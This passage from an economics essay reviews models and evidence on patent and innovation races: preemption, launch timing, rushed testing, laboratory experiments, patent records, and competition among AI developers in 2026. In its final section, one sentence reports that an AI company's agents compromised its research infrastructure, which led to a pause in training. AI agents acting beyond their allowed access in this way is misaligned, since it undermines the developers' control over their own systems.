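Some of these reasons to compete disappear if research becomes more predictable or easier to observe. ε-preemption returns in Fudenberg and colleagues' model as the information lag approaches zero, and in Liu's as the gamble becomes less variable. Vickers finds something similar when he divides a tug-of-war into smaller stages, so that no single stroke of luck matters much. If a firm needs a two-stage lead to win, a follower halfway to defeat still works half as hard as it would if the firms were level. If the same distance is divided into ten stages, that fraction falls to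 about one 33,000th, and the follower has almost no chance of recovering.

Doraszelski's result depends on a different assumption, that knowledge and current effort add separately to the hazard rate. A leader can therefore stop working and still have a good chance of success. If accumulated knowledge produced nothing without further research, the model would have to multiply the two contributions instead. Doraszelski expects this would give the leader more reason to keep working and could let it pull further ahead.

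## Whether rivals launch too early or wait too long

In the races described so far, a discovery was usually worth the same whenever it came, so the only reason to go slower was the cost of speed. But many innovations become more valuable if a firm waits, because parts get cheaper, the market grows, and engineers find more of the faults. A firm that could launch today has to weigh a better or cheaper product next year against the risk that a rival launches first.

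### Claiming an innovation before it pays

Barzel (1968), in *Optimal timing of innovations*, argued that competition to be first can use up an innovation's entire net value, even if only one competitor does the work. Haddock, in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*, retells the argument with farmland. Farmers in the East produce 200 a year. The same effort on a vacant plot in the West would produce 100 today, but that figure rises by 10 a year and will match the East's in ten years. The best plan is to leave the plot empty until then.

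If the plot belongs to whoever occupies it first, nobody can wait that long. A farmer who moves in year nine gives up 10 that year and keeps the surplus of every later year. Another farmer would give up a little more to move in year eight, and so on back to the present. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a farmer who moves today loses output worth 424 over the first ten years and gains the same amount from the years after that, so the new land makes nobody richer.

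The loss is complete only if the competitors have the same costs and the same information. A farmer who alone knew the land was unusually good would need to move only slightly before the others and would keep some of the gain.

An owner with a secure title would wait the full ten years. Barzel therefore suggested granting or auctioning the exclusive right to develop a technology, as Kitch recounts in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*. Haddock points out that nobody can auction an idea before someone has had it. For inventions, he prefers a claim that expires. If the claim in the example lasted seventeen years, the length of an American patent when he wrote, the first claimant would make it in year five instead of today. A shorter term would reduce the rush further, but it would also give people less reason to look for new ideas.

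### Two firms choosing a launch date

In Barzel's model, the losing firm never enters the market. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), Fudenberg and Tirole studied firms that can all adopt a technology eventually, so each has to compare adopting first with adopting later.

Suppose that launching a product costs $100 million today and that this cost falls at a continuous rate of 15 percent a year. A firm with the market to itself earns $10 million a year, two firms earn $4 million each, and the interest rate is 5 percent. Waiting a year saves a firm roughly 20 percent of the launch cost, because the cost falls and the firm pays it later. A firm should launch when a year's profit reaches 20 percent of the cost. The follower, earning $4 million a year, should launch when the cost has fallen to $20 million, after 10.7 years. A leader that could not be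 beaten to the market would launch at a cost of $50 million, after 4.6 years.

| Date of the first launch | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $29.8 million | $35.1 million |
| 7 months | $35.1 million | $35.1 million |
| 2 years | $43.8 million | $35.1 million |
| 4.6 years | $48.9 million | $35.1 million |
| 8 years | $43.7 million | $35.1 million |
| 10.7 years | $35.1 million | $35.1 million |

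The follower launches at 10.7 years no matter when the leader launches, so the follower's payoff doesn't depend on the leader's launch date. The leader's payoff is lower than the follower's if the leader launches before seven months. It is higher for launches between seven months and 10.7 years, with a peak at 4.6 years, and the two payoffs are equal again at 10.7 years.

Neither firm can secure the peak payoff. If one plans to launch after 4.6 years, the other can launch a day earlier and collect $48.9 million instead of $35.1 million. The first firm would then do better to launch a day before that. The undercutting stops at seven months, when launching first earns no more than launching second. At any earlier date, each firm would rather let the other go first. Fudenberg and Tirole call this result rent equalization and show that it need not hold with more than two firms.

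The first launch now costs $92 million instead of $50 million. The leader loses $13.8 million because of the rush, and the follower gains nothing. But customers get the product four years sooner, and if having it is worth more than about $3.9 million a year to them, the public gains from the rush even though the firms lose.

If the firms could commit to launch dates in advance, as in Reinganum's 1981 model, one could claim the 4.6-year date and keep the advantage. They undercut each other because each can change its plan until it launches.

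Whether rivals launch too early or too late also depends on the cost of following. *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2014) lets the second firm's launch cost differ from the first's. As in Doraszelski's model, cheap copying turns the race into a waiting game. In this model, the firms do best at the copying cost where that switch happens. If the follower in the example could launch for 69 percent of what the leader would pay at the same date, leading after 4.6 years and following would both be worth $39.7 million, so neither firm would have a reason to hurry or to hold back.

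### When both firms hold back

Firms that already share a market may prefer not to adopt a new technology. Suppose two firms each earn $10 million a year from an old technology. If only one firm adopts the new technology, it earns $14 million a year and its rival earns $6 million. If both adopt, each earns $11 million. The cost of adopting starts at $100 million and falls as before.

If both firms adopt together, each gains only $1 million a year, so they do best to wait 20 years, until the cost has fallen to $5 million. Waiting leaves each firm $5.5 million better off in present value than if the technology had never existed. Neither gains by adopting sooner. A firm left behind would recover $5 million a year by adopting, so it would follow by year 9.2 if its rival had already adopted. A firm that adopted first before year 9.2 would lose at least $3 million overall, and one that did so later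 would be followed at once and gain no lead.

A much worse outcome is also possible with the same figures. If each firm expects the other to adopt, one adopts after 3.6 years and the other after 9.2, and both end up $19.5 million worse off than if the technology had never existed. The leader adopts only because being left behind for longer would be even worse.

Fudenberg and Tirole prove that late adoption by both firms can be an equilibrium if the gain from moving first is small enough. They also argue that when one equilibrium is better for everybody, it is the most reasonable one to expect. That seems fair when two firms know each other's profits well, but less convincing when either has doubts, because a firm that trusts its rival to wait loses a lot if the rival moves first. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) return to mutual restraint in a setting where a disaster could end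 both firms' profits.

### Waiting for news about the market

In the models so far, firms know how fast costs will fall and how much the product will earn. If they don't know, they have another reason to wait. When a firm can't get its money back after investing, waiting a year lets it learn more while it can still decide not to invest. Economists call the value of this flexibility the option value of delay.

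*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000), a working paper that became an article in 2002, shows that fear of a rival only sometimes destroys the incentive to wait. In its model, two firms each pay once for a laboratory, as in Loury's, but the value of the patent rises and falls unpredictably until one of them wins it. Each firm decides how valuable the patent must be before it starts research.

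In the example below, a laboratory costs $10 million and makes the discovery at a rate of 0.05 a year, the interest rate is 5 percent, and the patent's value has no trend. A laboratory with no rival would break even on average if it started when the patent was worth $20 million. Volatility is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage changes in that value.

| Patent value at which research starts | Volatility of 20% | Volatility of 50% |
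|---|---|---|
| One firm with no rival | $37 million | $85 million |
| One owner of two laboratories | $38 million, then $94 million | $96 million, then $174 million |
| Rivals that race to start | $24 million, then $47 million | $42 million, then $87 million |
| Rivals that both hold back | Not an equilibrium | $128 million for both |

When volatility is low, the rivals must race, and both start far earlier than a common owner would choose. The leader gives up almost all the option value of waiting in order to start first.

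When volatility is high, rivals can both delay research. Each knows that opening a laboratory would lead the other to start sooner, because a firm loses by waiting once its rival is active. Both prefer to put off the patent race that would follow. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one breaks away near the end. The first laboratory then opens later than a common owner of both firms would want, but the second opens too early, so a long quiet period ends in a burst of research.

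The early race is still possible at high volatility, as in the previous example. Weeds follows Fudenberg and Tirole in expecting firms to choose the outcome that is better for both.

In her calculations, rivals are more likely to hold back when volatility or the discount rate is higher, or when the hazard rate of discovery is lower. A low hazard rate matters because a laboratory that will probably take decades to make the discovery gains little from a head start of a few months. A high discount rate makes paying for the laboratory later more attractive.

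Competition authorities usually approve a joint research venture if it will carry out projects that the firms would not undertake separately. But Weeds concludes that where rivals would otherwise race, a joint venture is beneficial because it would delay the research.

Two other models suggest that pauses can arise under assumptions different from hers. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* models two firms that expand repeatedly in a growing market. High volatility leads them to invest together at the date that is best for society. In a model by Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026), firms learn the results of their research only after a lag. They alternate between periods of declining investment and complete breaks, and the breaks disappear if the lag is short enough.

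### Progress that a rival cannot see

In Weeds's model, firms know immediately when a rival opens a laboratory. In Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), *Preemption Games with Private Information*, competitors improve their inventions in secret before patenting them. Until a rival files for a patent, a firm cannot tell whether that rival has nothing or is about to file.

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016), in *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*, use this idea to study when firms file. Each firm works until it has a breakthrough, which arrives at random and which nobody else sees. Its invention then gains value, quickly at first and more slowly later. The first firm to file ends the race. If U is the value of filing now and U′ is the rate at which that value is growing, the firm files when

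U′ = c + rU + Nλ(U − L)

The left-hand side is what another year of work would add. The right-hand side is the sum of the costs of waiting, which are the year's research spending c, the interest forgone on the value the firm could already have, and the risk of being beaten. If each of N rivals has breakthroughs at rate λ, that risk is Nλ a year, and a beaten firm would get L instead of U.

Suppose an invention's value climbs toward $100 million after the breakthrough, with the remaining gap closing at a rate of 0.5 a year. Each rival has breakthroughs at a rate of 0.25 a year, the interest rate is 5 percent, and losers get nothing. For now, assume that continuing research costs nothing.

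| Rivals | Time from breakthrough to filing | Value when filed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 years | $91 million |
| One | 2.0 years | $63 million |
| Three | 1.0 year | $38 million |

If the inventor captures the invention's whole social value, 4.8 years is also best for society. Competition then produces earlier patents on worse inventions. Hopenhayn and Squintani give the example of Alexander Graham Bell, who knew that competitors were filing applications and rushed his own to the patent office before he had finished the telephone. Elisha Gray filed a notice of his own invention on the same day.

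Other forces push firms toward waiting too long. A firm ignores the money its rivals spend while the race continues, so it has too little reason to end the race. If each of the two firms in the example spent $5 million a year, a joint owner would file after 2.6 years instead of 4.8, and the rivals would file after 1.7, which is still too early but by much less. A firm may also file too late if it expects to drop out of the next race, because it gains nothing from letting others build on its work. An earlier version of the 2011 paper adds that duplicated spending is mainly a problem early in a race, and preemption mainly late in one.

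A stronger patent gives the inventor a larger share of the invention's value. This encourages a firm to file sooner, because it raises the reward for filing and increases the loss from being beaten. But it also makes further improvement more profitable, so the firm may wait longer. With one rival and research costs of $5 million a year, raising the inventor's share from half to all of the value delays filing from 1.4 years to 1.7. If research costs nothing to continue but filing costs $10 million, the same change brings filing forward from 2.4 years to 2.2. Hopenhayn and Squintani cite a study by Josh Lerner of 177 changes in patent policy across sixty countries, which found some evidence that applications first rise and then fall as patents get stronger.

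They also fitted a version of their model with repeated races to the American seed industry of the late 1980s. They had no data on how quickly a new seed gains value, so they chose a growth path that came close to the observed research times and returns. In the fitted model, the best research period was 43 percent longer than the one firms chose, and the seeds firms patented were worth 62 percent of what the best policy would have produced. Weaker patents raised welfare by 46 percent, mostly because the industry could support two firms instead of four. With the number of firms fixed, the gain was only 5 percent. The case for weaker patents in this industry therefore relies on a guess about how much the seeds would have improved with longer research.

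Secrecy can also slow firms down. In *Potential Competition in Preemption Games*, a firm doesn't know whether it has a rival, and this uncertainty tends to preserve some of the profit that a visible race would destroy. *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) models firms that privately learn whether a shared opportunity is good. If a firm's rival hasn't invested yet, the rival may have seen bad news. Firms therefore collect more evidence before investing when their findings are more likely to be private. Requiring every firm to publish its findings would remove this reason for caution, and Bobtcheff and colleagues warn that such rules may backfire, especially when competition is severe.

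### How competition shortens testing

Early launch occurs under more than one form of research. In Whitmeyer's *Distributional Competition* (2026), each firm chooses how likely it is to succeed by each date, at a cost that can take many forms. Breakthroughs come sooner than they would under a plan that maximized the firms' joint payoff. But each firm chooses only once, at the start, so unlike the firms in Weeds's model, it cannot wait to see how the market develops or to avoid provoking a rival.

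Testing is one of the easiest things for a hurried firm to cut. Hopenhayn and Squintani's filing rule also applies to a firm that has a working product and is looking for faults. Suppose the product is worth $100 million minus $40 million in expected losses from undiscovered faults. Testing reduces those losses at a rate of 0.5 a year and takes time but no money. The hazard rate of a rival launching first is 0.25 a year, and the interest rate is 5 percent.

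| Situation | Time spent testing | Expected losses from faults at launch |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 3.0 years | $9 million |
| One rival, and the loser still earns $50 million | 14 months | $22 million |
| One rival, and the loser earns nothing | 7 weeks | $38 million |

The firm in the last row launches after seven weeks, even though it pays for all its faults, because another year of testing would save it less than it expects to lose by being beaten. Leaving something for the loser restores much of the testing, even though the rival is just as fast.

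If customers bear half of the losses, the firm tests for 1.6 years instead of 3.0, even without a rival. If it has a rival and the loser gets nothing, it doesn't test at all.

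## What laboratory experiments and real races show

Researchers have tested three predictions of these models: that a firm gives up once it falls behind, that a leader works harder than a follower, and that rivalry makes competitors rush and do lower-quality work. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides who starts ahead and what each player can see, but the players have only a few dollars at stake. Competitors in industry and science have more at stake, but researchers must work out afterwards who was racing whom, and they seldom learn who quit.

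### Followers who keep going

Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, directly tested whether followers quit. Their game adapts the 1983 model, in which firms complete a fixed number of steps and cannot see how fast a rival is currently moving. Two players start with some knowledge points, and the first to reach 16 wins a prize of 20. In each round, a player can add no points, one point for 0.2, or two points for 0.8. If both invest in the same round, each also gains a free point, because the rivals learn from each other. If they tie exactly, they split the prize.

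In equilibrium, as in that model, players who are level race to the end, and a player two or more points behind gives up. If both start a long race with no points, each pays for six fast rounds and earns 5.2. Together they earn 10.4, but they could have earned 16.8 by cooperating. A player who starts two points ahead earns 17.2, and the other earns nothing.

Ninety-four people each played ten races, against a new opponent each time, for a total of 470 races. Some races started level and others with a gap of two or four points. In the five long races at least one player started from zero, and in the five short ones both players started at least halfway to the target. Players who started ahead were predicted to win and did so about 95 percent of the time, but the followers did not behave as predicted.

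| Position at the start of a round | Points bought per round in equilibrium | Actual average, long races | Actual average, short races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1, if the lead is two points or more | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0, if the gap is two points or more | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Some of the followers' effort in the table is consistent with the model, in which players exactly one point apart vary their speed unpredictably. But every uneven race began with a gap of at least two points, and in equilibrium those followers would never have started. Their spending wasted part of the prize in races where the model predicts no waste, though races that began level wasted more.

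Trailing players had little reason to quit. One point cost only 1 percent of the prize, and staying in gave them a chance to benefit if the leader made a mistake. A player who stopped investing could only wait for the leader to finish, whereas a firm that quits can move its scientists to another project.

Inexperience explains some of the followers' persistence. About half the players began with the long races, and as followers they bought 1.10 points a round. The others played five short races first, and as followers in the long races they bought only 0.59. In the short races, however, followers bought almost the same amount whether they were new to the game (0.97) or experienced (0.95).

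Kassab and Xie also found that players invested more after a round in which they received the free point, and concluded that learning from a rival encourages research. But only players who invest can receive the free point, so the pattern could arise partly because some people invest in every round.

An earlier experiment by Zizzo tested the 1987 model of Harris and Vickers, in which luck plays a part and the leader does nearly all the research once the gap is wide. Zizzo found no such drift towards monopoly among 36 players. The sample is small, but followers in both this experiment and the later one, which did not involve luck, kept spending when in theory they should have stopped or nearly stopped.

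A third experiment suggests why. Kassab and Xie report that Breitmoser and colleagues (2010) had people play a series of races with no fixed end. The players responded less to changes in the rules than a strict equilibrium predicts. The results fitted better with a version of equilibrium in which people make mistakes, but make them less often when they cost more. If that is right, followers in a real race should quit more readily than those in a laboratory, because a research programme that is likely to fail costs much more than a few cents.

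### Whether the leader works harder

In Kassab and Xie's experiment, players who were tied invested most, then leaders, then followers, as the multi-stage models predict. This order held in both long and short races.

In Zizzo's experiment, leaders invested no more than followers unless the follower was far behind. The model predicts that leaders will invest more, and in Vickers's three-stage example their effort is always at least 1.5 times the follower's. With 36 players, though, the experiment could have missed even a fairly large difference. Players who were level invested more as they neared the finish, as predicted. But investment tended to rise with progress in general, which the model does not explain.

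Differences in the rules may explain some of the disagreement. In Kassab and Xie's game, research involves no luck, so a leader who matches the follower's pace cannot lose, and spending a little more makes winning certain. In Zizzo's game, a leader could make all the right choices and still lose to a lucky rival.

Two other experiments that Kassab and Xie describe fit the idea that competition is most intense between equals. Aghion and colleagues (2018) found that stronger competition in the product market led level players to invest more and players who were behind to invest less. Silipo (2005) let players do their research jointly. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish.

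Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that disk drive firms trailing the leader innovated more, after accounting for technological opportunity, shortages of finance and firms entering or leaving. Lerner chose this industry because racing is unusually easy to identify there. The maker with the highest storage density could take significant market share from its competitors, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI like disk drives*. The link between trailing and innovating was weaker where firms made drives for their own use or where there were many entrants. Firms in those cases have less reason to watch one particular rival, so the weaker link supports the view that rivalry was part of the cause.

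This is consistent with the laboratory results, because being "behind" meant something different in each setting. A disk drive leader had an existing product to protect, while players in the laboratory did not. Lerner interprets the pattern this way, in line with Reinganum's model, where the incumbent invests less. Lerner also studied firms' decisions to innovate rather than the effort behind each improvement, and a trailing firm may find the next improvement easier because the leader has already shown that it can be done.

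### Whether drug companies react to each other

These predictions all assume that firms respond to their rivals. Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, tested that assumption with more than seventeen years of internal records from ten major drug companies. They compared spending on individual research programmes because company-wide budgets mix dozens of unrelated projects. Their data cover the search for promising compounds, not the clinical trials that come later.

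In a winner-take-all race, each firm tends to speed up when its rival does, so their spending should rise and fall together. Cockburn and Henderson found only a very weak correlation between firms' spending, and it was not robust to controlling for scientific opportunities that would have attracted every firm at once. Changes in firms' spending were uncorrelated. A firm's past spending on a programme best predicted its current spending, probably because a company cannot expand or shrink a laboratory quickly.

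Cockburn and Henderson also found that a firm's research was more productive when its rivals' programmes were doing well. If one firm's discovery used up an opportunity, its rivals' research should have become less productive. Their *Scale, Scope and Spillovers* similarly finds that knowledge passing between firms may contribute a lot to research productivity. Drug discovery therefore looks less like a contest for a single prize than people often assume, and Cockburn and Henderson conclude that the more extreme forms of rent dissipation are probably a poor description of it.

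The weak correlation is less conclusive than the evidence on productivity. In a multi-stage race, one firm's early success can speed it up and slow its rival down. Across many programmes, these opposite reactions could cancel out and leave no correlation. Cockburn and Henderson accept that strategic behaviour could produce almost any pattern in such data. They also had no measure of what the discoveries were worth to society, so they could not judge whether the companies did too much research or too little.

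### Rushed work in structural biology

The evidence that competition lowers quality is stronger, and the best of it comes from academic science. Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive scores every structure on how well it fits the experimental data, so researchers can measure the quality of the work separately from the importance of the protein.

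Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied the first deposited structures of 20,434 proteins. They estimated how promising each protein had looked beforehand by predicting its citations from facts already known, such as the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

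The promising proteins were 4 percentage points, or 60 percent, more likely to be the subject of a race than unpromising ones. Scientists finished them more than two months sooner, compared with a median project length of about a year. The structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a typical structure of a promising protein would be worse than about three-quarters of those of unpromising proteins.

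Important proteins may also be harder to work on, but adjusting for the size of the molecule, which is a good guide to difficulty, hardly changed the result. Hill and Stein also compared ordinary laboratories with structural genomics groups, which receive federal money to cover a wide variety of proteins. These groups care less about being first, and only about 20 percent of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80 percent of everyone else's. Quality fell more steeply with a protein's promise in the laboratories that compete to publish, whereas difficulty alone should have produced the same decline in both kinds of laboratory.

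A follow-up survey experiment with researchers from several fields randomly varied how competitive a project appeared to be. Researchers who thought a project was very competitive said they would work faster and make fewer quality checks. Survey answers are weaker evidence than observed behaviour, but the random assignment rules out the project's difficulty as the cause.

Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a whole new experiment, which cost about $120,000 for a typical structure. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving structures whose quality had suffered from racing. The estimate does not subtract any benefit to other scientists from having the first version two months earlier.

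A poor protein structure can be redone. The study cannot show how far competitors would cut corners if a fault could do lasting harm or would cost them their own reward.

### Unsafe choices in an imitation AI race

In July 2026, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) addressed part of that question with an online experiment. Participants played in pairs as rival technology companies, and the analysis covered 338 of them. In each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately: 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending it. The player who had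 moved further won a prize of 100, which was split if they tied.

Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

Participants often chose Unsafe, even when the maximum risk was 90 percent. The payoffs make this less surprising. The table shows what a player could expect in a nine-round race, the average length, against a rival who always chose Safe.

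| Player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in every round | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Unsafe in every round | 109 | 49 | 12 |

A single Unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize by half a step and adds little risk, so players gain from some unsafe behaviour at every level of danger. The rival can respond by choosing Unsafe too, and each such response raises the risk for whoever wins.

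Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. Participants played no more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. Their general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate task, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 individual choices. The clearest pattern is that players imitated their rivals. When a player was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

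The evidence for an effect of position is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step of lead, so players who were behind took more risks. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, a lead was instead associated with slightly more risk in the estimates. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations may not be causal.

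The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people match a rival's shortcuts, and weaker evidence that falling behind makes them reckless. It did not test quitting, because players could not leave the race. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the results do not show how people behave when one competitor's shortcut can ruin the others.

### Patent races that leave a record

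A firm that loses a patent race may never receive a patent, so the public record usually shows only the winner. Thompson and Kuhn's *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?* (2017 working paper, published in 2020) identifies some of the losers from rejected patent claims. The US patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months. In that time, a second firm can apply for the same invention without knowing about the first application, and the examiner will later reject the overlapping claims.

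Thompson and Kuhn searched 4.2 million documents from patent examiners for rejections of this kind. In one pair, Cardiac Pacemakers applied in April 2005 for a patent on a way of detecting heart events, and its competitor Pacesetter applied eight months later. Both received patents, but Pacesetter's covered less than it had asked for.

Thompson and Kuhn found that 10 to 11 percent of patents were in races like this one. The share was almost 16 percent in computing, 13 percent in communications and 5 percent in biotechnology. Among losing applicants, 33 percent abandoned their application, compared with about 12 percent of winners. The other 67 percent of losers still received a patent, though a narrower one. In their 2019 slides, Thompson and Kuhn conclude that, unlike in theory, the winner in practice takes more but not all.

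To measure the effect of winning, they compared firms that had filed within six months of each other, where small accidents could decide who was first. Winners were 11 percent more likely to do related research afterwards and did 14 percent more of it. The true effects may be larger, because the comparison leaves out most losers that abandoned their applications. Winning one race had no detectable effect on a company's total research spending or profits, which is unsurprising because the largest firms win and lose many races in roughly equal numbers.

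These races show that followers do not always drop out at the first sign of a lead, but they cannot show how often followers do drop out. Suppose that in 80 of 100 races the follower sees that it is behind and quits within months, while in the other 20 both firms apply for a patent. Patent office records would include both rivals only in those 20 races, in all of which the follower stayed to the end. Thompson and Kuhn acknowledge that their method misses races in which a competitor leaves early. The Protein Data Bank has a similar gap, because it has no record of a team that gives up before depositing a structure.

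The preemption models predict that a follower quits when it knows it is behind. Because of secrecy, many of the firms in these pairs did not know they were behind, and some may not have known they had a rival at all. Their persistence is therefore poor evidence of what an informed follower would do.

The low share in biotechnology could be a sign of preemption. Patents are stronger in that field, so a firm loses more when a rival gets the patent and has more reason to stay out of a race it expects to lose. In IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation*, Thompson suggests that firms there may avoid races by buying competitors or leaving a line of research, rather than risk paying for expensive medical trials and ending up without a patent. But biotechnology may also have fewer direct competitors to begin with, and the records are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

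### Two reasons to stay in a race

Even when researchers can see that a follower has stayed in the race, they may not know whether it expects to catch up or is content with second place.

In the earlier two-stage race with a prize of 100, the follower quit as soon as its rival finished the first stage. It would stay if it could finish that stage at a rate above 0.7 a year instead of 0.5, because it would then have a good enough chance of drawing level. It would also stay at the 0.5 rate if a firm still working when its rival won received a prize worth 8. An observer would see the same decision in both cases, but in the first the follower has reason to compete even if the winner takes everything, while in the second a small cut in the losers' prize would drive it out.

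Finishing second is often rewarded in the settings where followers persist. Most losing patent applicants receive a narrower patent. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that structural biology teams beaten to a result were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, though their work attracted less attention than the winner's. A scientist therefore has good reason to finish even with no hope of being first.

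In Kassab and Xie's races, the loser received nothing and still had to pay for its research, so those who fell behind could not have kept investing for the sake of a second prize. They must have persisted out of hope, by mistake or because staying in cost little. An experimenter could measure how much a reward for second place matters by raising it while leaving the chance of catching up unchanged.

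## Do leads last in the race to build advanced AI?

Several companies trying to build advanced AI have fallen behind and kept spending, as followers did in the laboratory experiments. The 1983 model predicts that any head start drives the rival out, but only if the leader can always stay ahead, the follower can see how far behind it is, and the prize is too small to cover both firms' research costs.

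### First place changes hands

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that combines the results of several standard tests. The table tracks first place on the index through most of 2026. Its first two rows come from two reports by the technology site The Decoder, one of which is *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

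| Date in 2026 | First place | Best model from another company | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 1 |
| February | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 4 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | about 5 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 2 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) and Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 5 |

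Google returned to first place on 28 October with Gemini 4 Carbon, which only selected users could try. Anthropic regained the lead twelve days later by releasing Claude Fable 5.2. The following week, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. First place therefore passed between companies at least four times in the year.

Google had advanced from well behind the leaders. In the summer, FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, found that Google's best models scored about 15 points below the leaders and ranked outside the top fifteen.

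Scores from different dates are hard to compare. Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5 at 64.9 in its June announcement and at 60 in July's. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a public record of the scores, explains that Artificial Analysis revises both the tests and the results. Gaps between models scored on the same day are more reliable, though a gap of one or two points means little.

The timing of releases can also make the lead look less secure than it is. Suppose company A's internal models are always one month ahead of company B's. Each company releases its newest model every four months, with B's releases midway between A's. Every new model then beats the rival's last one, which is two months old, so first place changes hands every two months even though A never loses its real lead. If A were three months ahead, B would never reach first place. Frequent changes at the top therefore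 suggest that the real lead is short, but they don't show which company holds it. Even Google's jump may be partly due to timing, since one of its best models in the summer dated from February.

A leader can also lose time to accidents. No company can rule out such delays, so none can be sure of staying ahead. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had compromised its research infrastructure. The company then paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, according to its *Research acceleration* (September 2026).

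### Behind and still spending

Some developers have stayed in the race without ever leading it. Many of them make open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest models are closed, so customers can use them only through the developer or its partners.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were an average of three months behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, it estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculates a gap of about three months for the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. By yaroslavvb's measure in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the gap peaked at almost ten months in December 2024.

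These followers may be further behind than the averages suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not.

Meta and xAI, which make closed models, have also kept investing while behind. In the autumn, Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Wonder 44 points and Claude Fable 5.2 65 points, though it did not score Meta's stronger version. In November, Elon Musk admitted that xAI's forthcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the International Business Times UK reported.

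A company may stay in the race because it hopes to overtake the leader or because second place pays. Musk gave the first reason, predicting that xAI's next model, Grok 5, would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. The prediction is weak evidence, since an owner has reason to sound confident to investors and staff whatever he expects. But xAI's best model had tied with OpenAI's in September, and Google had come back from further behind.

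The chance to profit from second place better explains some of what Meta and the open-weight developers do. Meta also sells Muse Ember, a weaker model that costs about a fiftieth as much per task as Muse Wonder. A customer who wants thousands of invoices sorted may prefer a cheap model that is good enough. The newsletter Interconnects says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible. But it also notes how far costs fall once an open model can do a task.

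If the price of second-best models collapsed, a company that had stayed in the race for those sales would cut its research, while one that expected to overtake the leader would have less reason to. Until something like that happens, an outsider can't tell how much each motive matters.

Sales also help show whether the prize can support two firms. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. So far the market has had room for more than one seller. But revenue is not profit, and the model compares the whole prize with the whole cost of research. In the earlier example with a prize of 150, the leader needed a head start of about six months. If AI is at all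 similar, leads of a few weeks or months are too short to make a well-funded follower quit.

### When AI speeds up AI research

A company with better AI may be able to use it to do research faster. Many people expect this to make leads permanent, but whether it would depends on how one measures a lead. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another. Each advances one level a month until it reaches level 12, when its AI becomes good enough to help with research and its pace doubles.

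| Month | Leader's level | Follower's level | Gap in levels | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 3 months |
| 3 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 3 months |
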